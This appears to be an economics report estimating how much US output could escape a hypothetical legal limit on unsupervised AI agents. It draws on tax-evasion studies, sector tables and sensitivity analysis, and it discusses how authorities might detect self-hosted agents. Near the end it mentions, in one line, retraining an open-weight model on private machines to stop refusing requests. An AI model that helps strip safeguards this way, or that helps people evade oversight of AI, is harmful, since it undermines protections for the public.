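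The auditors found that taxpayers had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income third parties reported and roughly 40% of the income they had to report themselves. Since third parties report about 95% of all income in Denmark, the overall evasion rate was only around 2%. Denmark has high taxes and a reputation for trust in government, but its evasion rate on self-reported income is similar to America's. The 40% figure is, if anything, too low, because even a thorough audit rarely uncovers cash that left no record.

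The following year the researchers tested whether the threat of an audit changes behaviour by sending letters to randomly selected employees before the filing deadline. Some letters said the tax authority would certainly audit the recipient, others said it would audit half of the recipients, and a control group received no letter. People who received a letter reported more of the income that only they knew about, and the certain audit had a stronger effect than the 50% chance. An audit the year before also made people report more. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits affected income that third parties reported, since there was almost nothing left to correct.

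Kleven and colleagues also tested whether people evade more when the tax rate is higher, by comparing taxpayers just above and below the points where the Danish rate jumps. A higher rate did increase evasion of self-reported income, but only slightly. Evasion depended far more on whether anyone else knew about the income than on how much tax the taxpayer could save.

### The case for high evasion of a delegation limit

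Under a delegation limit, the closest equivalent to an employer's wage report would be the records of the company that hosts a model. The company can see how many requests a customer sends, when, and for what kind of work, and a government could require it to report them. Someone who moves the model onto her own machine removes the only third party that could inform the authorities, which leaves her in the same position as a sole trader. If tax evasion is a guide, evasion of the limit would probably rise from a few percent to somewhere near half.

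Breaking the limit is in one respect even easier to hide than income. A tax evader has to keep money out of the bank or explain where it came from, but a translator who lets an agent finish her work and doesn't read the result can invoice every customer, take payment by bank transfer and pay all her taxes. Nobody could tell from her payments how she made the translation. Authorities would have to look for breaches inside the formal economy, so the 5% to 8% that EY finds outside it is not an upper limit on breaches.

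Governments also might not pay to enforce a delegation limit. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the IRS collected $6.5 billion from audits in fiscal 2025, down from $10 billion a year earlier, after losing almost 10,000 audit and collection staff. The IRS lost these staff even though analysts find that each dollar spent on tax enforcement brings in several. An agency that enforced a delegation limit would raise no money apart from fines, so it would be an easier target for cuts.

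### The case for low evasion

The strongest reason to expect less evasion of delegation limits than of taxes is that the reward is often smaller. The assumed limit requires only a human decision, so a producer who breaks it saves only the time spent reviewing the work, while a tax evader keeps the whole tax.

A freelancer who does 200 jobs a year at $100 each and is taxed at 30% would save $6,000 by hiding the income. If she paid her taxes but stopped reviewing her agent's work, she would save $1,400, assuming each review takes ten minutes and she values her time at $42 an hour. If the fine for either offence were $10,000, a 14% yearly chance of being caught would cancel the gain from skipping reviews, while tax evasion would still leave her ahead at 50%. She could save the same time by signing off on the work without reading it, which wouldn't require hardware to host her own agent.

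EY attributes 67.1% of the informal economy in high-income countries to tax rates. If that is roughly right, tax rates motivate about two-thirds of the evasion there, and a limit on delegation does not create that motive.

The reward grows with volume, though. Suppose an online shop's agent answers 300 customers a day, and a person would need two minutes to check each answer. That is ten hours of work a day, or $73,000 a year at $20 an hour, so the shop has far more to gain than the freelancer. The Danish finding on tax rates also weakens the whole argument, because it suggests people respond more to the chance that someone else will know than to the size of the gain.

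In the Baltic survey, 53% of managers said that taking part in the informal economy is never justified, 38% said that it depends, and 9% found it largely acceptable. Renerte and Sauka, in work that Sauka and Putniņš summarise, then asked 1,461 of the managers how justifiable tax evasion would be in different circumstances. On a five-point scale, acceptance was 0.80 points higher in a scenario where the government wastes nearly all its revenue, and 0.22 points higher in one where evaders are never caught. Whether almost none or almost all of their competitors cheated made no consistent difference.

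That last result is only weak evidence against a spiral in which each breach of a delegation limit provokes the next, because the managers were judging what is justified, not saying what they would do. An owner who is losing customers to a rival with an unsupervised agent might think it wrong to copy the rival and do it anyway. The result on government waste may apply better to delegation limits. People would probably cooperate more with a limit they see as protecting their livelihoods than with one they see as a favour to large firms with compliance departments, but no survey has tested this.

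### What might give a home agent away

Tax inspectors use indirect evidence as well as reports. They compare a restaurant's declared sales with the amount of food it buys, and they notice when someone with a small declared income builds a large house. AI agents also leave indirect signs, but it is unclear whether anyone could interpret them.

Self-hosted AI agents are much harder to detect through power use than indoor cannabis farms, which police have long found through electricity bills. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents who suspected an Oregon man of growing cannabis under lamps at home used his utility records and pointed a thermal camera at his house. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that using the camera was a search, which required a warrant. A single grow lamp can draw 1,000 watts, whereas the graphics processor of the Mac in the Stanford tests drew 268. Running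 day and night, the processor uses 6.4 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with a little under 30 for an average American home and about 9 for an electric car driven 30 miles a day. A power company could attribute the increase to ordinary appliances, such as a second fridge and a heater.

A firm that runs the largest open-weight models on its own server is easier to detect. Eight data-centre chips draw several kilowatts before cooling, which would stand out in an office with five desks. But the firm could have a lawful reason for them, because a delegation limit would still allow it to use local models, as long as it didn't let them make the decisions.

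Sales records for hardware have the same weakness. Suppose a million people and businesses in a country own a machine that can run a good agent, and 5% of them use it to break the limit. Inspectors who picked buyers at random would visit, on average, 19 innocent owners, such as gamers, video editors and law-abiding businesses, for each guilty one. Even when they visited a guilty owner, they could prove nothing without reading the files on the computer.

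Output is a better clue. A firm of two translators that invoices for 60,000 words a day delivers about twelve times what two people can translate by hand. AI may lawfully do the translating, so the test is whether two people could have checked it. At a careful 100 words a minute, each can read 48,000 words in eight hours, or 96,000 between them, so the firm could just about have reviewed everything. At 200,000 words a day it could not. Authorities who see the invoices could therefore catch producers whose output far exceeds what their staff could check. Producers who keep to a believable volume would escape this check, but the fear of standing out would stop some small firms from growing as much as their agents would allow.

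Customers and former employees may provide better evidence of rule-breaking than meters or sales records. A customer who gets a nonsensical refund letter can complain, and a dismissed bookkeeper knows whether anyone read the accounts, though a sole trader has no bookkeeper who could report them.

### Low, central and high values of v

The tax data suggest that between 6% and 55% of small producers would breach the limits. The lower rate applies when someone else reports the income, and would carry over if complaints, invoices and hardware records worked about as well as a bank's report of interest payments. The upper rate applies when nobody else reports it. The central estimate remains 30%, which is roughly the midpoint and is below the 40% that Danish auditors found. It is somewhat above the 9% to 24% implied by GAO's fraud estimates because sole traders probably account for more than their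 share of deliberate evasion.

In all three cases, larger firms break the limit a quarter as often as firms with fewer than 20 employees, which make 18% of output. This ratio is in line with the court filings. The last step removes producers who would sign an agent's work unread instead of hosting a model. No data exist on how many would do so, so the shares in the fourth column are guesses.

| Case | Small producers' breach rate | v before empty signatures | Share who would sign unread instead | v |
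|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 2% | Half | 1% |
| Central | 30% | 12% | A third | 8% |
| High | 55% | 21% | None | 21% |

In the central case, for instance, 18% times 30% gives 5.4%, and 82% times 7.5% gives 6.2%. These add up to 11.6%, and two-thirds of that is 7.7%, which appears as 8% in the table.

The central value is close to the size of the informal economy in North America and most of Europe, but the similarity is partly coincidental. The informal economy includes much manual work and hidden wages, while v covers only work that local agents can do and that no checkpoint blocks. The result also depends on a sector's mix of firms. If small firms make 40% of the reachable output, as they might in professional services, the same central assumptions give 11%.

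The central value of 8% assumes that larger firms break the limit a quarter as often as small ones. If they broke it half as often, the value would rise to 12%. No tax audit can settle which rate is right, because wage reports show the IRS what large employers pay their staff but not whether a manager reads what the software sends out.

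## A sector-by-sector estimate for the United States

The share of work that a government could stop at a checkpoint ranges from about 90% for prescribing and 80% for executing trades to 5% for advice and almost none for software that a firm writes for its own use. The share is higher where customers need something that only a licensed company can supply than where the product is text or code.

To combine the cases, the estimate weights each one by the output behind it, for ten groups of American industries, using the formulas R = s × a × h × (1 − g) and E = R × v.

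### Sector shares of output

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) reports value added for each industry in the second quarter of 2025, when GDP was $30.49 trillion at an annual rate. Dividing an industry's value added by GDP gives s. Professional and technical services, for example, added $2.47 trillion, or 8.1% of GDP.

The St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* data series, updated on September 30, 2026, now puts finance and insurance at $2.64 trillion for the same quarter, 10% more than in the 2025 table. The estimate keeps the older table so that all the shares come from one set of accounts. If GDP were unchanged, the newer figure would raise finance from 7.9% to 8.7% of GDP and R by less than 0.1 percentage points.

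The mix of industries is also shifting slowly towards services, where agents can do more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) reports that private services grew by 2.7% in 2025 and private goods production by 1.2%, after inflation.

Real estate and rental is the largest private sector, at 13.9% of GDP, but most of its value added is rent, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay to themselves. No one works to produce that rent, so agents cannot take it over. The estimate therefore assumes that a tenth of the sector's output comes from work such as managing and selling property.

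Government produces 11.3% of GDP, but the estimate leaves it out because a government can give its own offices orders and inspect their computers. If civil servants could reach about as much work as office staff elsewhere, with half of that work behind internal checks, government would add roughly 0.5 points to R. At a breach rate of 5%, it would add only 0.02 points to E.

### How much of each sector's work agents can do

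No study measures a, the share of a sector's work that agents can do, for every industry. This report estimates a by multiplying the share of the work done at a desk by the share of that desk work that agents can finish.

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) provides a stand-in for desk work. It uses surveys about the content of American occupations to classify them by whether people could do them entirely from home. About 37% of jobs qualified, ranging from 83% in educational services and 80% in professional services, the second highest, to 4% in hotels and restaurants. The measure is crude because it treats each job as either all desk work or none, so it misses the hour a day a nurse might spend on records and includes the half day a manager might spend in meetings.

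The evidence on finished work is mixed. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compared the models' work with the human work without knowing which was which. The best model matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

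GDPval probably overstates what an agent can do alone. Each task comes with a complete brief and the files it needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that more context improves the results. They also expect models to save time and money when paired with human oversight, but a producer breaking the limit on delegation would leave out that oversight.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a far lower result. The best agent delivered acceptable work on 2.5% of 240 real freelance projects. Many of the projects involved video, animation or three-dimensional design, which are poorly suited to language models, and agents have improved greatly since then. The figure is a reason for caution about long, loosely specified projects, but it would be a poor estimate for ordinary office work in late 2026.

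Two other well-known sources measure something different from *a*. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024) counts a task as exposed if AI could halve the time a person needs for it, which doesn't require delegating the task. The *Anthropic Economic Index*, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupation, measures what people already use AI for. Its first report, in February 2025, found that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. Usage can differ from what agents could do alone, because people may not yet use agents for work that agents can do, and they use AI for plenty of work that it could not do alone.

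The central assumption is that agents can finish half of all desk work acceptably without supervision, with a low value of 25% and a high value of 75%. In professional services, a is therefore 80% × 50%, or 40%.

### The inputs

In the table, "measured" values come from official statistics, "inferred" values come from evidence about something closely related, and "judged" values are informed guesses. The column labels apply to every value except the value of a for real estate, which rests on the guess that a tenth of the sector's output comes from work.

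| Sector | s (measured) | Jobs possible at home | a (inferred) | h (judged) | g (judged), with range | v (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | 80% | 40% | 45% | 15% (5% to 30%) | 11% |
| Information | 5.5% | 72% | 36% | 50% | 10% (0% to 20%) | 7% |
| Finance and insurance | 7.9% | 76% | 38% | 40% | 35% (15% to 60%) | 7% |
| Head offices and administrative services | 5.0% | 49% | 25% | 40% | 10% (0% to 20%) | 7% |
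| Wholesale | 6.2% | 52% | 26% | 40% | 10% (0% to 20%) | 8% |
| Retail | 6.3% | 14% | 7% | 40% | 20% (5% to 40%) | 8% |
| Real estate and rental | 13.9% | 42% | 2% | 40% | 30% (10% to 60%) | 11% |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.7% | 25% | 13% | 40% | 20% (5% to 40%) | 8% |
| Manufacturing and construction | 13.8% | 21% | 11% | 40% | 10% (0% to 20%) | 8% |
| Other private industries | 14.5% | 25% | 13% | 40% | 20% (5% to 40%) | 9% |

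The last row includes transport, hotels, restaurants, private schools, farms, mines and utilities. Where a row combines several industries, its share of home-based jobs is an average weighted by value added.

The tests of local models suggested that h, the share of agents' work that private machines can handle, is 60% for software and 40% for other desk work. The table assumes that software makes up half of the desk work in the information sector, which also includes broadcasting and telephone companies, and a quarter in professional services.

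Some values of g combine several activities. In health care, suppose half of the work local agents can do is paperwork, a fifth is advice, a fifth is diagnosis and a tenth is prescribing. With g at 5% for paperwork and advice, 30% for diagnosis and 90% for prescribing, the average is 18.5%, which the table rounds to 20%. Finance gets 35%, the figure for a sector in which execution and custody make up 40% of what local agents can do, assuming banks' payment systems resemble brokers in this respect. Professional services get a slightly higher value than freelance work because courts and building authorities require a licensed person's signature. No earlier case covers wholesale, real estate or manufacturing, so their values are weaker guesses.

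For v, the tax and court evidence gave three assumptions: small producers would break the limit on 30% of their output, larger ones a quarter as often, and a third of the rule-breakers would sign an agent's work unread instead of hosting a model. If w is the share of a sector's reachable output that comes from firms with fewer than 20 employees,

v = ⅔ × 30% × (w + (1 − w) / 4) = 5% + 15% × w

With w at 40% in professional services, v is 11%. In the table, w is 10% in information and finance and between 15% and 40% elsewhere. These values of w are judgements informed by the firm-size figures.

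### Results for ten sectors

Professional services and finance are useful to compare because they have nearly the same output and nearly the same share of work that agents can do.

| Step | Professional and technical services | Finance and insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP (s) | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Agents can do it (× a) | 8.1% × 40% = 3.24% | 7.9% × 38% = 3.00% |
| Private machines can do it (× h) | 3.24% × 45% = 1.46% | 3.00% × 40% = 1.20% |
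| No effective checkpoint (× (1 − g)) | 1.46% × 85% = 1.24% | 1.20% × 65% = 0.78% |
| Producers who break the limit (× v) | 1.24% × 11% = 0.14% | 0.78% × 7% = 0.05% |

The two sectors start 3% apart, but professional services ends up about two and a half times as large. Checkpoints account for much of the gap, and the large number of small practices accounts for most of the rest.

The next table gives R and E as percentages of GDP and ranks the sectors by their central values. The low case uses the lowest values of a, h and v and the highest of g, and the high case does the reverse. h ranges from 15% to 90% for ordinary desk work and from 40% to 90% for software. Based on the tax evidence, v is about 0.15 times its central value in the low case and 2.75 times in the high case.

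| Sector | R low | R central | R high | E low | E central | E high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical services | 0.24 | 1.24 | 4.2 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 1.26 |
| Information | 0.22 | 0.89 | 2.7 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Finance and insurance | 0.09 | 0.78 | 3.4 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Other private industries | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Wholesale | 0.10 | 0.58 | 2.2 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
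| Manufacturing and construction | 0.09 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Head offices and administrative services | 0.08 | 0.45 | 1.7 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.05 | 0.32 | 1.3 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Retail | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.6 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Real estate and rental | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.3 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **5.6** | **21** | **0.01** | **0.5** | **4.8** |

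In the central case, self-hosted agents could produce 5.6% of GDP, or roughly $1.8 trillion a year, without passing an effective checkpoint. Producers who would actually break the limit account for about 0.5% of GDP, or roughly $150 billion, and part of that output would exist even if everyone complied. The dollar figures are based on the St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Gross Domestic Product*, which put GDP at $31.9 trillion a year in early 2026.

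The sectors rank in the same order for R and E because v varies much less between sectors than the other terms do. Information moves to first place when sectors are ranked by the share of their own output within reach, which is 16% in information, 15% in professional services and about 2% in retail.

Without checkpoints, R would be 6.8% instead of 5.6%, so they block less than a fifth of what local agents could do. The effect is small because the strongest checkpoints, such as those on trading and prescribing, protect activities that make up a small part of the economy's desk work.

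### Why sector averages mislead

Multiplying economy-wide averages would be quicker, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose, for simplicity, that an economy has two sectors of equal size, private machines can do everything that agents can, and there are no checkpoints. In building, agents can do 5% of the work and rule-breakers make 30% of the output. In office services, agents can do 60% of the work and rule-breakers make 5% of the output.

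| | a | v | a × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Office services | 60% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 17.5% | 2.25% |

The true share is the average of the last column, 2.25%. Multiplying the average a by the average v gives 32.5% × 17.5%, or 5.7%, about two and a half times the true share, because it applies the builders' readiness to break rules to office work. The true share minus this product is the covariance of a and v, which measures whether they rise and fall together across sectors. The covariance is negative here, but if rule-breaking were concentrated where agents are most useful, it would be positive and the product would be too low.

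This error is small in the ten-sector table. Multiplying the table's averages gives an R of 5.4% and an E of 0.47%, almost the same as adding up the sectors. But the table derives v from firm size alone, which keeps v between 7% and 11%. The error would be larger if v followed the informal economy, where Latvian builders hide far more than wholesalers do.

Averages also mislead within a sector. Applying the 42% share of home-based jobs to all of real estate's output, including rent, would raise the sector's R from 0.08% to 0.82% and move it to third place. Information combines software firms with telephone companies, so using a single value of h for the sector could be a similar mistake.

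### How competition enlarges the evaders' share

So far the rule-breakers' share of output has been fixed, but a producer who saves the cost of human review can charge less and win customers from those who obey. How many customers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch when prices differ. With a constant elasticity, the ratio of the quantities that evaders and compliant firms sell is

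q_e / q_c = k × (p_c / p_e)^σ

where p_e and p_c are their prices and k reflects everything else that buyers care about. Multiplying each quantity by its price gives the ratio of their sales:

m_e / m_c = k × (p_c / p_e)^(σ − 1)

Suppose evaders have 5% of the market when prices are equal. Then k is 5/95, or 0.0526. If compliance raises costs by 20%, compliant firms pass the full increase on to customers, and σ is 4, the ratio of evaders' sales to compliant firms' sales becomes 0.0526 × 1.2³, or 0.0909. The evaders' share of sales is then 0.0909 / 1.0909, or 8.3%. Their share of quantity is higher, at 9.8%, because their work is cheaper.

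A 20% cost is high for a law that requires only a human decision. For the freelancer who would spend $7 of her time reviewing a $100 job, the extra cost is about 7%. The table shows how the 5% share changes under different assumptions.

| Extra cost of compliance | σ = 2 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 8.3% | 15.9% |

Elasticities are probably high for product descriptions or routine translation, where buyers can hardly tell suppliers apart, and low for a family's accountant. If weaker local models led buyers to value the evaders' work 10% less, the evaders' effective price advantage would shrink from 20% to 8%, and their share would reach only 6.2% with σ at 4.

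If the 20% cost and an elasticity of 4 applied across the economy, v would rise from about 8% to 14% and E from 0.5% to 0.8% of GDP. The calculation assumes that evaders can grow without attracting attention, but a small firm that delivers far more than its staff could review may attract it. It also leaves out compliant firms that start copying their evading rivals, which would raise v further. Kulveit and colleagues' warning that firms with strict oversight lose ground to firms without it applies to both the growth of evaders and this copying.

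### Which term moves the result most

Changing one term at a time, while the others stay at their central values, shows which of them matter.

| Term changed | R, low to high | E, low to high |
|---|---|---|
| a (what agents can do) | 2.8% to 8.4% | 0.24% to 0.71% |
| h (what private machines can do) | 2.4% to 12% | 0.20% to 1.0% |
| g (what checkpoints block) | 4.5% to 6.5% | 0.38% to 0.55% |
| v (who would break the limit) | no effect | 0.07% to 1.3% |

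Willingness to break the limit has the largest effect on E, changing it by a factor of about 18, but it also has the least direct evidence. For R, the quality of local models matters most. Checkpoints matter least within the ranges judged plausible for them. A government could probably reduce E more through complaints, audits and a law that people regard as fair than by ordering more companies to check.

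That conclusion could fail in one sector, finance, where raising g from 15% to 60% cuts R by more than half. Orders to banks and brokers would therefore be worthwhile.

### Local models in 2028

Even if local models stay as far behind the frontier as they are now, h would probably rise. Patwardhan and colleagues found that frontier models' results on GDPval improved roughly linearly. Suppose the share of desk work that the best agents can finish grows by 15 points a year, from 50% in 2026 to 80% in 2028. Local agents can now do 40% of what the best agents do, or 20% of desk work. That puts them 30 points behind, which is two years at the assumed pace.

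If the two-year lag persists, local agents in 2028 will be able to do 50% of desk work, as the best agents do in 2026. Then h would be 50 / 80, or about 63%. The gap between local agents and the best agents would be a smaller share of what the best agents can do by then. With g and v unchanged, R would rise from 5.6% to about 13% of GDP and E from 0.5% to 1.1%.

With a lag of ten months, closer to Epoch AI's estimates for models that fit on a gaming card, local agents would be 12.5 points behind, and h would start higher, at 75% today, and reach 84% in 2028. The tests of whole tasks suggest that local models fall further behind on long jobs than on the benchmarks in such indexes, so the central case uses 40%.

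Some evidence supports continued gains on the harder questions. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the best local models improved by 50% on reasoning questions between 2023 and 2025, compared with 32% on everyday chat. But the projection depends on developers continuing to publish strong models and on people being able to afford machines with enough memory to run them. If either condition failed, h would fall as the frontier moved ahead.

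### A country with a large informal economy

In a country where much of the economy is already informal, v would be higher and everything else probably lower. Hardly anyone there gives an empty signature, because nobody asks for one. Suppose that firms with fewer than 20 employees make half of the reachable output, that these firms would break the limit as often as Americans misreport income that nobody else reports to the IRS (55%), and that larger firms would do so a quarter as often. Then v is 55% × (50% + 50% / 4), or 34%, about four times the American figure.

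But more people in such a country farm, build, drive or sell on the street, and agents can do little of that work. Suppose a is 8%, compared with an average of about 18% across American private industries. A computer that can run a capable agent may cost as much as a clerk earns in a year, so h might be only 20%. If g is 10% and private industries produce 90% of GDP, R is 90% × 8% × 20% × 90%, or 1.3%. Multiplying R by v gives an E of about 0.45%, almost the same as in the United States.

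The two countries would have similar totals for different reasons. The American total could rise sharply if more producers became willing to break the law. The other country's total would rise mainly if capable machines became cheap or desk work grew. Low wages there also reduce the motive, since an owner saves less by dismissing a clerk who earns $2 an hour than one who earns $20. GDP statistics there miss some production, so estimates as a percentage of GDP are less exact.

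### Whether multiplying guesses gives false precision

The estimate of E multiplies five uncertain numbers, and the spread of results gives some support to the objection that such a product looks scientific but is meaningless. E runs from 0.01% to 4.8% of GDP, a range of about 400 to one, so the central value of 0.47% is not accurate to the second decimal place.

However, the extremes require every term to be at its worst at once. If the errors in the terms are independent, some will cancel. Their combined effect can be estimated by taking the logarithm of each term's effect on the result, adding the squares of the logarithms, taking the square root and converting back to a factor. At their upper limits, a, h, g and v multiply E by about 1.5, 2.1, 1.15 and 2.75. Multiplying these together gives a factor of 10, but combining them as independent errors gives 3.8. By this method, E lies between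 about 0.05% and 1.8% of GDP, and R between 1.8% and 13%.

The errors are partly correlated, because one assumption often affects every sector. If large firms broke the limit half as often as small ones, instead of a quarter as often, v would rise by about half in almost every sector. The narrower range therefore somewhat understates the uncertainty. The shape of each term's error is also a guess.

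All of this uncertainty would remain without the multiplication. Claims that self-hosted agents would "gut" a delegation limit, or that only hobbyists would bother, also rest on guesses about how good local models are and how many people would cheat, but readers can't see which guess matters most. Keeping the terms separate also lets readers replace one value and recalculate. In all three cases, professional services rank first in R and E, and retail and real estate rank last. Even in the high case, at least 79% of GDP stays out of reach.

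### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Another objection is that economic output is the wrong thing to measure, even if the estimates are correct. Some activities matter far more than their share of GDP, so a limit that holds for 99.5% of output could still fail in the activities that matter most. Political persuasion is one example. The Mac in the Stanford tests took 31.5 seconds per message. At that speed, 100 such machines could write about 274,000 replies a day to people on social media, for around $100 in electricity. If a campaign's volunteers ran them, national accounts would record little more than the cost of the electricity, however much the replies affected the election.

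AI research raises the same concern, because better agents would change every other number in the estimate. Checkpoints are stronger for the largest projects, since training a frontier model takes a data centre whose owner a government can identify. But private machines are enough for smaller work, such as retraining an open-weight model to stop refusing certain requests, and people can share the result as a file.

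This objection is right that R and E do not measure danger. They measure how much paid work would move beyond the limit, which is what matters for Kulveit and colleagues' concern that people lose influence when the economy no longer needs their labour. A government worried about persuasion or dangerous research would do better to write specific rules for those activities and judge those rules by the harm they prevent.

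The same formula can account for a sector's importance if importance replaces output as the weight. Suppose a country decides that political persuasion accounts for 5% of the harm that unsupervised agents could do, although it produces only 0.1% of output. If local agents could do 60% of that work without passing a checkpoint, persuasion would add 0.06 points to R weighted by output and 3 points to R weighted by harm. Nobody publishes official statistics on harm, so the weights would be political judgements, and people would disagree about them much more than about a sector's output.
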